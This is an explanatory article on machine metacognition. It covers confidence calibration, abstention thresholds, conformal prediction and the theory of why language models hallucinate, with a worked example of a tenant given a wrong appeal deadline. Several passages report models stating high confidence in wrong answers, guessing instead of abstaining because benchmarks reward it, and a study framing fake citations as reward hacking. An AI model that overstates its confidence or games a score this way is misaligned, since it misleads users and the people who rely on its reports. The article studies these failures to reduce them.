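# Machine metacognition for reliability: calibrated confidence, self-models and runtime monitoring

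## Confidence, self-models and monitoring: the terms and how they are measured

Machine metacognition is an AI system's ability to monitor its own processing and use the result to decide what to do next. The term comes from psychology, where it includes a student's sense of which chapters she has mastered. In machines, it describes a function and implies nothing about consciousness. Interest in it has grown with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because they will answer almost any question and some of their answers are wrong. The practical question is whether a system can signal a likely error early enough for a person or another program to step in.

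Suppose a tenant loses an eviction hearing and asks an AI assistant how long she has to appeal. The limit where she lives is ten days. The assistant answers thirty, in a fluent paragraph that names a statute and describes the filing procedure, and she files ten days late. Nothing in the text distinguishes this answer from a correct one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) say in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that such errors often come in an authoritative tone. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for wrong information given without a suitable qualification. By their definition, "thirty days, but I am unsure, so check with the court" would have been an error but not a hallucination, and it might well have led the tenant to phone the court.

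### Two levels

In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) split thinking into an object level, which does the work (recalling a name, learning a list), and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring updates that model with information from the object level. Control lets the meta level start, continue or stop activity at the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. Control yields no information about what is happening at the object level, so it needs monitoring to guide it. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism that monitors but cannot control "spylike". A confidence score that an assistant computes but nobody uses is an example.

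Nelson and Narens allowed that the meta level could be wrong, and treated a person's report about her own memory as a reading from an imperfect instrument, whose distortions an experimenter can study. In one experiment they describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would get it right on a later test, but then recalled only 49%. In another, people judged which number-word pairs they would later recognise. Their judgments hardly changed from one occasion to the next, but were almost useless for predicting what they recognised. Nelson and Narens eventually attributed this to people having barely learned the pairs. They held that even inaccurate judgments matter because people act on them. For example, a student who feels sure stops studying. An AI system has the same problem when its next step depends on a bad confidence score.

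Three devices can provide the warning signal in an AI system. A confidence estimate is a number or phrase that expresses how likely a particular answer is to be right. It resembles what Nelson and Narens call retrospective monitoring, a person's judgment about a response they have just made. A self-model is whatever a system uses, inside the model or beside it, to predict its own performance or behaviour. Its forecasts resemble what they call prospective judgments, which concern a later test. A runtime monitor is a component that watches inputs, outputs, internal signals or results while the system is in use, and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback.

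In the tenant's case, the confidence estimate might have been 55% for the answer "thirty days". A self-model might have used the assistant's poor record on local court deadlines to predict a likely error before the assistant answered. A runtime monitor might have detected, over several weeks, that answers to eviction questions had begun to draw corrections because the legislature had shortened the time limit.

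In a similar taxonomy from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) distinguish metacognitive knowledge (of one's own limits, for example), monitoring (which includes confidence and noticing errors) and control (which includes correcting them). In people, confidence is usually thought to rest on a separate, second evaluation of what the mind has already represented. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, caution that a language model may not form this second evaluation unless its architecture or prompt supplies one. The two levels do not have to be inside one model, since the meta level of a working system can be a second program or a person reading logs.

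### From estimate to action

In each pass through the loop, the system produces a candidate answer, estimates how likely it is to be right, and compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate clears the threshold, the system answers. Otherwise, it can retry (with a search, a different method or a larger model), abstain (decline to answer) or escalate (pass the case to a person or another system). A retry produces a new estimate, and the loop starts again. With a threshold of 90%, the tenant's assistant would have held back its 55% answer and searched the court's website. If it had found the ten-day rule there, its estimate might have risen to 97% and it would have answered. It could have sent her to a legal-aid lawyer if the site had been down.

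People seem to do something similar when they search their memories. According to Nelson and Narens, people who retrieve a plausible answer check it against a confidence threshold before giving it, and people who retrieve nothing keep searching only while they still feel that they know the answer. They also describe people who find no better candidate, lower the threshold and give the answer they had first held back. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) could go wrong in the same way if its designers let it return its best candidate so far when it runs out of retries.

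The threshold for answering is separate from how much the system knows. Nelson and Narens cite studies in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers and high altitude on Mount Everest made them give fewer. In both cases, the chance of correct recall stayed the same, but people's willingness to answer changed. In an AI system, the designer sets the threshold, and the right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a needless referral. Yona and colleagues complain that many reports of "reduced hallucination" reflect a higher threshold for answering, with no improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

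Accurate error detection does not necessarily improve results. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) points out that in some classification problems a detector can find wrong labels very reliably without raising overall accuracy, because knowing that a label is wrong does not supply the right one. A system can also perform well with an imprecise detector. Shakarian cites a system for turning mathematical text into equations that reached an accuracy of 0.877 even though its error signal had a precision of only 0.488, meaning that more than half of its alarms were false. An alarm there led to a call to a more powerful language model, so a false one did little harm. A false alarm that halts an operation on a patient does far more harm, so the same signal could be good enough in one setting and useless in another.

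### Calibration and discrimination

What the loop can do with a confidence estimate depends on the estimate's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which psychologists also call sensitivity or resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the absolute level of the numbers. Neither property guarantees the other.

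Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. System B gives 95% to 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 60% to the other 400, of which 160 are right.

A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy, the share of right answers, on the vertical axis. If a system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. System A has one point, at 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, which is on the diagonal. System B has two points below the diagonal, one at 95% confidence and 90% accuracy and the other at 60% confidence and 40% accuracy. B's average confidence is 81% and its overall accuracy is 70%, so on average it is overconfident by 11 percentage points.

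Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_g - \mathrm{confidence}_g\bigr|$$

This is 0 for A and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11 for B. The result can depend on how the analyst chooses the groups, since overconfidence and underconfidence within one group cancel out.

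The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In System A every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. System B has 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 540 × 240 = 129,600 pairs, the two tie in 70,800, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in the other 9,600. The AUROC is therefore (129,600 + 35,400) / 210,000, or about 0.79.

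The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

System A has a Brier score of 0.21 and System B about 0.168. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. B's score equals the 0.21 it would get by quoting the average success rate every time, minus 0.06 for its discrimination, plus 0.0175 for its poor calibration.

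| | System A | System B | System B with corrected numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.168 | 0.15 |
| Error rate on the other 600 answers after 400 go to a person | 30% | 10% | 10% |

B is the better choice, even though A has a perfect ECE and B has a poor one. Escalating B's 400 doubtful answers leaves 60 errors in the other 600, an error rate of 10%. A gives every answer the same confidence, so the 400 to escalate can only be chosen at random, which leaves the error rate at about 30%. B's fault is also easier to repair. An engineer with a record of similar past cases can replace "95%" with "90%" and "60%" with "40%", which gives the last column of the table. Relabelling can't help A, because the wrong answers would still have the same confidence as the right ones.

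B's overconfidence can still cause harm. A lawyer who takes "95%" at face value expects one error in twenty and gets one in ten. A rule to "answer whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong" would let through all 400 of the 60% answers, of which 240 are wrong. Calibration matters whenever someone reads the number as a probability or sets the threshold in absolute terms. The repair also depends on new cases resembling past ones, so it can fail under distribution shift (a difference between the data behind the correction and the data the system now receives).

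Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it has to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The simulation was fitted to one published reliability diagram, and a different distribution of confidence would give different percentages. (System B, with an AUROC of 0.79, loses 160 of its 700 correct answers, or 23%, in going from 30% errors to 10%.) Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the full curve of correct answers kept against error rate, because a single AUROC figure doesn't show how many correct answers are lost in reaching a particular target.

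AUROC can also mislead when used to compare systems. Confidence separates right from wrong more easily when the task is easy for the system, so a higher AUROC may reflect greater ability at the task and no better self-assessment. Psychologists correct for this with a ratio from signal detection theory, the statistical account of how an observer picks a signal out of noise. The ratio is *meta-d′* divided by *d′*. *d′* measures how well the observer tells the alternatives in the task apart. *Meta-d′* measures, on the same scale, how well confidence tells right responses from wrong ones. It is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A system with a *d′* of 2.0 and a *meta-d′* of 1.2 has a ratio of 0.6. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) interprets a ratio of 1 as meaning that confidence captures all the information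 behind the responses. Below 1, some of that information is lost, and above 1, confidence draws on information that did not drive the response. The ratio also corrects for a general tendency to be confident or cautious. It is hard to apply to language models because it typically needs a fixed set of response options or an outside judgment of correctness, and it varies with how the experimenter elicits confidence. Nelson and Narens avoided *d′* in their own work because most memory experiments offer no way to test its distributional assumptions. The ratio is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model's self-assessment is good for a model of that ability than to someone deciding which answers to escalate, who can ignore it and look at the error rate that remains.

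All of these measures need an answer key. Yona and colleagues propose one that doesn't, called faithful uncertainty, which requires the wording of an answer to match the model's own consistency. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This looks easier to achieve because it requires only information inside the model. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover the worst case, in which the model is consistently wrong. If the assistant wrongly answers "thirty days" every time, a confident tone is faithful, but the tenant still misses her deadline. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them.

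### The argument for a design principle, and three objections

Some researchers want metacognition to be a general principle of AI design, not just a feature of a few products. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue for this on safety grounds. They think the main risk for now is that systems people rely on will simply fail them, as with a shoddy surgical robot, incompetent tax advice or a biased parole algorithm. They predict that calibrated confidence would direct attention to the most likely risks, self-models would help to anticipate failures, and continual monitoring would help to recognise dangerous moments. Shakarian finds that most engineering work is on detecting errors and trying to correct them, and very little is on regulating effort, the control half of metacognition as psychologists describe it.

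Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, make the case in terms of resources. They suppose a model that can run in several modes *c*, some cheap and some expensive, and a controller *π* that picks a mode for each case. Training should then minimise

$$\text{average of}\;\bigl[\text{loss} + \alpha\cdot\text{cost}(c)\bigr] + \beta\cdot\lVert\pi\rVert$$

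where the loss measures errors on the task, the last term is the overhead of the controller, and α and β set how heavily the two kinds of cost count. Using one mode for everything is the special case in which the controller costs nothing. A controller is worth having only if it saves more on individual cases than it costs to run.

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per question and a strong one costs 10. Using the strong model alone for 1,000 questions costs 10,000 units. If System B is the cheap model and passes only its 400 doubtful answers to the strong one, the total is 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 units, so the scheme saves money as long as the confidence estimate costs less than 5 units per question. With System A, the controller has no basis for choosing which answers to pass on. The resource argument therefore also depends on discrimination, and where discrimination is poor, the overhead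 of estimating confidence brings no benefit.

Their own demonstration is quite different from the tenant's problem. It concerns federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model without pooling their data. Of 20 participants, 4 trained on images with false labels. The central server inspected each contribution and could exclude suspicious ones. Methods that excluded the bad participants more accurately produced a better shared model. The server did perform monitoring and control, but it was assessing other machines' contributions, so the result gives little reason to expect that a language model can assess its own answers.

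Chuprov and colleagues answer three objections. One is that computing power will keep getting cheaper, so using it carefully will matter less. They reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make systems more robust at any scale, and that using less computing power has economic and environmental benefits anyway. Those benefits have no bearing on reliability, and the added robustness is an expectation. The arithmetic above gives a better reply. More computing power might raise the number of right answers from 700 to 900, but if all 1,000 still carry the same confidence, nobody can tell which 100 are wrong.

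Others think it is enough to generate several answers, verify them and keep the best. The reply is that this multiplies the computation and is often impossible in real-time or safety-critical work. That seems right for a robot performing surgery, but much less so for a legal memo, where an extra minute matters little. The objection is also partly about terminology, because a verifier that rejects an answer is producing a signal and acting on it, which is monitoring and control by Nelson and Narens' definition. The remaining dispute is whether to spend the effort before or after the answer is generated.

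A final objection is that metacognition already exists in AI under other names, such as methods that adapt the amount of computation to the input. Chuprov and colleagues largely agree, but respond that these separate efforts lack a common theory. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and report that papers often use the word for having a model review and revise its output. The objection somewhat weakens the case for using the term, but not the case for seeking a usable warning signal, since that search can draw on any of these methods.

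A harder problem, which Chuprov and colleagues raise themselves, is that a model that detects errors also makes them. Adding a second detector to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second can make errors too. Evidence is needed to establish how often the signal fails and on which cases.

### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of that evidence support different conclusions. A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, so it can show that something is impossible or guarantee an error rate, but it cannot show whether a given hospital's patients meet those assumptions. Benchmark tests measure calibration and discrimination for particular models and questions. Burnell and colleagues want more such tests, but insist that they do not replace evaluating a system in the workflow where people will use it.

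Experiments on self-access test where a model's confidence signal comes from. The model may have privileged self-access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same question and the model's past record would lack, or it may only have learned which questions tend to be hard. The source affects whether the signal will remain reliable on unfamiliar questions. Training experiments can show that calibration improves with practice on a set of tasks, but they are persuasive only to the extent that the gain carries over to other tasks. Engineering tests of monitors measure how many failures an alarm catches, how early it catches them and its false alarm rate, usually with faults that the engineers chose.

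A good signal does not help if a busy clinician ignores it or a client reads "60%" as a yes. Trials with people measure how they respond to signals, though the participants are often volunteers with little at stake. Records from medicine, surgery, law and finance provide the most direct evidence of harm, but they often lack a comparison group and omit errors that nobody noticed.

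## What theory proves about abstaining, guarantees and guessing

The example of the tenant's assistant gave no reason for setting the threshold at 90% rather than 60% or 99%. A result from 1970 derives the threshold from how bad it is to be wrong and how bad it is to ask for help.

### Chow's rule

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow set out the rule for when a machine that sorts inputs into classes should reject a case, leaving it undecided. His model assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a rejection. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the average penalty is lowest if the machine rejects a case whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting.

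Suppose an error costs 100, escalation costs 5 and a right answer costs nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering costs 100(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than 5 only when *p* is above 0.95, so the system should answer in that range and escalate otherwise. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. If an error cost only 10, the threshold would drop to 0.5. The escalation cost should include the mistakes of whoever takes the case. When an error costs 100, escalating to a lawyer whose time costs 3 and who gets 2% of such questions wrong costs 3 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.

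The rule needs the true probability, so miscalibrated confidence can raise costs. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 97%, but only 850 are right. Under the rule it escalates none of them, and the 150 errors cost 15,000, whereas escalating everything would have cost 5,000. Now suppose it gives 90% to 1,000 answers of which 980 are right. It escalates them all for 5,000, when answering would have cost 2,000. Overconfidence is more dangerous at these prices because it can waste up to 95 on a single case, compared with at most 5 for underconfidence.

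*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an Apple language model that runs on the user's device and found an extreme case. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. On factual questions, 67.9% of its answers were wrong but stated with at least 80% confidence. Under the 95% rule, the model would almost never escalate, and the penalty for its errors would average roughly 68 per question. A different threshold would not help, because the model's confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

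Several thresholds can do better than one when a system's probability estimates are wrong only for certain classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a threshold for each class and reports an advantage in classifying remote-sensing images. For example, if a system is overconfident only when it labels a field as wheat, raising the threshold for wheat alone sends more of those images to a person without also sending more images of forests.

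### Coverage and error rate

The consequences of errors and abstentions are often hard to quantify, so a hospital may find it easier to decide that a system should be wrong in at most 2% of the cases it handles alone. Selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline cases, describes such a system by its coverage (here the share of cases it answers) and its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a calibrated system gives a confidence of 99% to 300 cases, 96% to 200, 85% to 200, 60% to 200 and 30% to 100. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and lets in more errors:

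| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on answered cases | Total cost (error 100, escalation 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 3 | 1.0% | 3,800 |
| 96% | 50% | 11 | 2.2% | 3,600 |
| 85% | 70% | 41 | 5.9% | 5,600 |
| 60% | 90% | 121 | 13.4% | 12,600 |
| 30% | 100% | 191 | 19.1% | 19,100 |

Chow's rule selects the row with the lowest cost, but a target error rate can select a different one. A manager who accepts 6% errors among the answered cases would choose 70% coverage, which adds 200 cases that each have a 15% chance of error. Answering one of these costs 15 on average, while escalating it costs 5. The overall error rate is still close to the 5% risk that Chow's rule tolerates in a single case, because the other 500 answered cases are safer.

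Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated just from how the rejection rate changes with the confidence threshold. If raising the threshold from 80% to 90% rejects another 200 cases, those cases must have had around an 85% chance of being right, so answering them would have produced about 30 errors. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without labels. The calculation again requires correct probabilities, and later proofs about estimating accuracy without labels also depend on assumptions.

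A labelled sample can be used to bound a model's error rate when its probabilities may be unreliable. Suppose an engineer fixes a confidence threshold, checks 300 cases above it and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The calculation would no longer hold if she had tried twenty thresholds on the same sample and reported the best.

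### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also relies on a labelled sample, but the system outputs a set of answers instead of one. The guarantee is about how often the set contains the right answer, which is what "coverage" means in this field. The simplest version is split conformal prediction.

1. Set aside *n* cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each case by how badly the right answer fits the model's output. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
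3. Choose a tolerated miss rate *a* and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 500 and *a* = 0.1, this is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the 451st smallest score.
4. For a new case, output every candidate answer that scores at or below that value.

Suppose the 451st score is 0.82, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 18%. The tenant's assistant gives thirty days a probability of 55%, ten days 25%, fourteen days 12% and five days 8%. The set is therefore "ten or thirty", which contains the right answer. Seeing two answers also gives the tenant a reason to phone the court.

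The proof takes only a few lines. Add the score of the new case's right answer to the 500 others. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The right answer is in the set if the rank is 451 or lower, and the chance of that is 451/501, or just over 90%. In general,

$$1-a \;\le\; \Pr[\text{right answer in the set}] \;\le\; 1-a+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

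where the upper limit assumes that no two scores tie. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated. A poor model gets the same 90%, but with larger sets.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, which they are if they are drawn independently from an unchanging population. If the legislature shortens the time limit after the engineer has collected her 500 cases, the new cases will differ from the old ones and the guarantee will no longer hold.

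The 90% is also an average over all the samples she might have drawn. With any one sample of 500 independent cases, long-run coverage usually lies between about 87% and 93%. The 90% also doesn't apply specifically to sets with one member. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain one answer, all 100 misses could be among them, and only 83% of those answers would be right. So if a system answers when the set has one member and escalates otherwise, its answers have no 90% guarantee.

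### When an average hides a group

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenants live in a county with unusual deadlines, and the set misses the right answer for all of them. If it contains the right answer for 900 of the other 950 (94.7%), overall coverage is exactly 90%. The guarantee holds even though the tenants in that county, 5% of the total, get no coverage.

A tenant would prefer a guarantee for someone with exactly her lease, county and dates. No method can provide this for every possible case without making its sets nearly useless, unless it assumes something about how similar cases are related. Suppose two worlds differ only in cases almost identical to hers, where the right answer is ten days in one world and thirty in the other. If such cases are rare enough, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the method receives the same data in both worlds and outputs the same set.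 For the guarantee to hold in both, the set must include each of "ten" and "thirty" at least 90% of the time. The same goes for any other possible answer, so with 100 candidates the set would contain at least 90 of them on average.

Guarantees for groups are more feasible. A crude method is to make the overall miss rate very low. If the sets miss 0.5% of all cases, a group that makes up 5% of cases has a miss rate of at most 10%, even if every miss falls in that group. With 500 held-out cases, this means using the 499th smallest score as the cutoff, so the sets include a great many wrong answers.

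Group-wise conformal methods run the procedure separately for each group. The county's 25 cases out of 500 get their own threshold, the 24th smallest of 25 scores, and the 90% guarantee then holds within the county. If the model is very inaccurate there, the threshold will be so loose that the set contains almost every candidate, which signals that the user should ask someone else. These methods are limited by data, because a 90% guarantee needs at least 9 held-out cases per group and a 99% guarantee needs 99. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 500 can't supply enough cases for each.

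Multicalibration allows groups to overlap and corrects the confidence numbers. It requires confidence to match accuracy, within a tolerance, at every confidence level in every group on a list. For example, System B from the previous section, with its corrected numbers, gives 90% confidence to 600 answers, of which 540 are right. Suppose 60 of the 600 concern the unusual county and only 30 of those are right. The other 540 then include 510 right answers, or 94%. The 90% figure matches the overall accuracy exactly but is far too high for the county, where only 50% of answers are right. A multicalibration algorithm searches for groups and confidence levels with such gaps, changes the confidence of those answers to their observed accuracy, and repeats until no large gap remains.

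The search has to end because every correction lowers the Brier score. Closing a gap of size *g* in a share *w* of the cases lowers it by *wg*². If the algorithm ignores gaps under 5 percentage points and groups under 1% of cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. Corrected System B starts at 0.15, so there can be at most 6,000 corrections. With too few labelled cases, the algorithm will make corrections based on noise. Somebody also has to list the groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover a county left off the list.

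### Free text

A conformal set is practical when the candidate answers can be listed, but a chatbot has too many possible replies to list. One adaptation deletes doubtful claims from the reply. Experts mark each claim in 500 held-out replies as true or false, and an engineer records the highest confidence attached to a false claim in each reply, or zero if the reply has none. The 451st smallest of these values becomes the cut-off. The system then deletes from a new reply every claim with confidence at or below the cut-off. By the same ranking argument, the edited reply has at least a 90% probability of containing no false claims.

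A reply with no false claims may also have no content. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds scoring rules into a model's training rewards, notes that marking single claims as unknown often leaves the remaining text incoherent, because claims can depend on each other, as the steps of a mathematical solution do.

Another adaptation generates several replies and withholds the whole reply unless they agree closely enough. With 500 held-out cases and a tolerance of 10%, the engineer chooses the lowest level of agreement at which the system would have given at most 49 wrong answers, provided that stricter levels never give more. On average, the system is then guaranteed to answer wrongly in at most 10% of all cases, counting those where it abstains. A system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong meets this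 guarantee, although half of its answers are false.

### Why language models guess

These methods assume that a system will abstain when its confidence is low. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such behaviour to two stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests reward guessing.

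The pretraining argument connects generating text with classifying it. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Set up a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as in the training data, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test if an examiner counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

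$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{test error rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The test can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, and the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to the test's error rate. When δ is small, the model gives rejected texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones receive at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total and the rest goes to errors.

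For example, suppose a birthday never appears in the training data and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Every probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects the right date along with the wrong ones, and its error rate is one half. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model generates a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

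*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, proved a related result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The newer version adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". Its lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, because that share estimates how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound includes correction terms, which are large for small samples. Even if δ is zero, they reduce the 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples and to about 8% with one million.

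The earlier paper's title is easy to misread, because "calibrated" refers to the probabilities with which a model generates texts rather than the confidence attached to an answer. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about an unseen birthday is uncalibrated in the paper's sense, yet its confidence in the answers it does give could be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

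Some errors do not come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount to a poor model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that compare two items, and separately on the facts needed to answer them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both facts right, it still got the comparison wrong 2.6% of the time at its high reasoning setting and 19.0% at its low one. The general bound covers such errors, but the share of facts that appear once in the training data does not predict them.

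### Grading and the proposed remedy

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, since even a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, which Kalai and colleagues argue favors models that guess.

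The team's peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Each abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would have reversed the ranking.

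Their remedy is to set a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 for *t* = 0.5, 3 for *t* = 0.75 and 9 for *t* = 0.9. This is Chow's rule in a different currency. Costs of 100 for an error and 5 for escalation give *t* = 0.95 and a penalty of 19.

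Penalizing errors is an old idea, for which Kalai and colleagues cite Chow among others. They add that each question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this practice because leaderboards rarely include separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best when the penalty is high, and one that guesses often scores best when it is low. Stating the penalty lets one model do well at every level by adjusting how often it abstains.

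They tested the incentive on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard. The model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. (They cite conformal abstention as a similar approach.)

| | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
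| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score under the stated penalty, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to adopt it only if grading includes the penalty. The safeguard also did better at a stated penalty of zero, but that was a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Telling them the penalty did not give them accurate enough probabilities to act on it. The experiment also involved no training, so it cannot show that models developed under open rubrics would hallucinate less.

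### Objections

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. Separating them would strengthen the argument about incentives. The study proposes to do so by comparing obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, because the model's ability is about equally low for both but the honest answer differs. It presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

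*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework of Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything that the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper separates valid texts from errors but assumes that the training data has no errors. The bound is more impressive because it holds even in this favourable case, but it doesn't cover falsehoods that a model copies from its sources.

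A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader detects the error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted clinically meaningful errors into answers from three medical benchmarks that grade with checklists. The most common result was an unchanged score, and sometimes the version with the error scored higher. Suppose a grader misses half of all errors and marks them as right. With a penalty of 9, guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 80%, instead of the intended 90%.

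Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite language models, warns that a model which answers "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either, according to the company's news site, IBM Think. A stated target partly meets this concern, because needless abstention forfeits points. Soule also expects hallucinations to persist and wants tools and verification layers on top of the model. Vempala, a co-author of the theory, told the same site that changing pretraining to favour "I don't know" might reduce overall performance, because nobody fully understands why the present method works so well.

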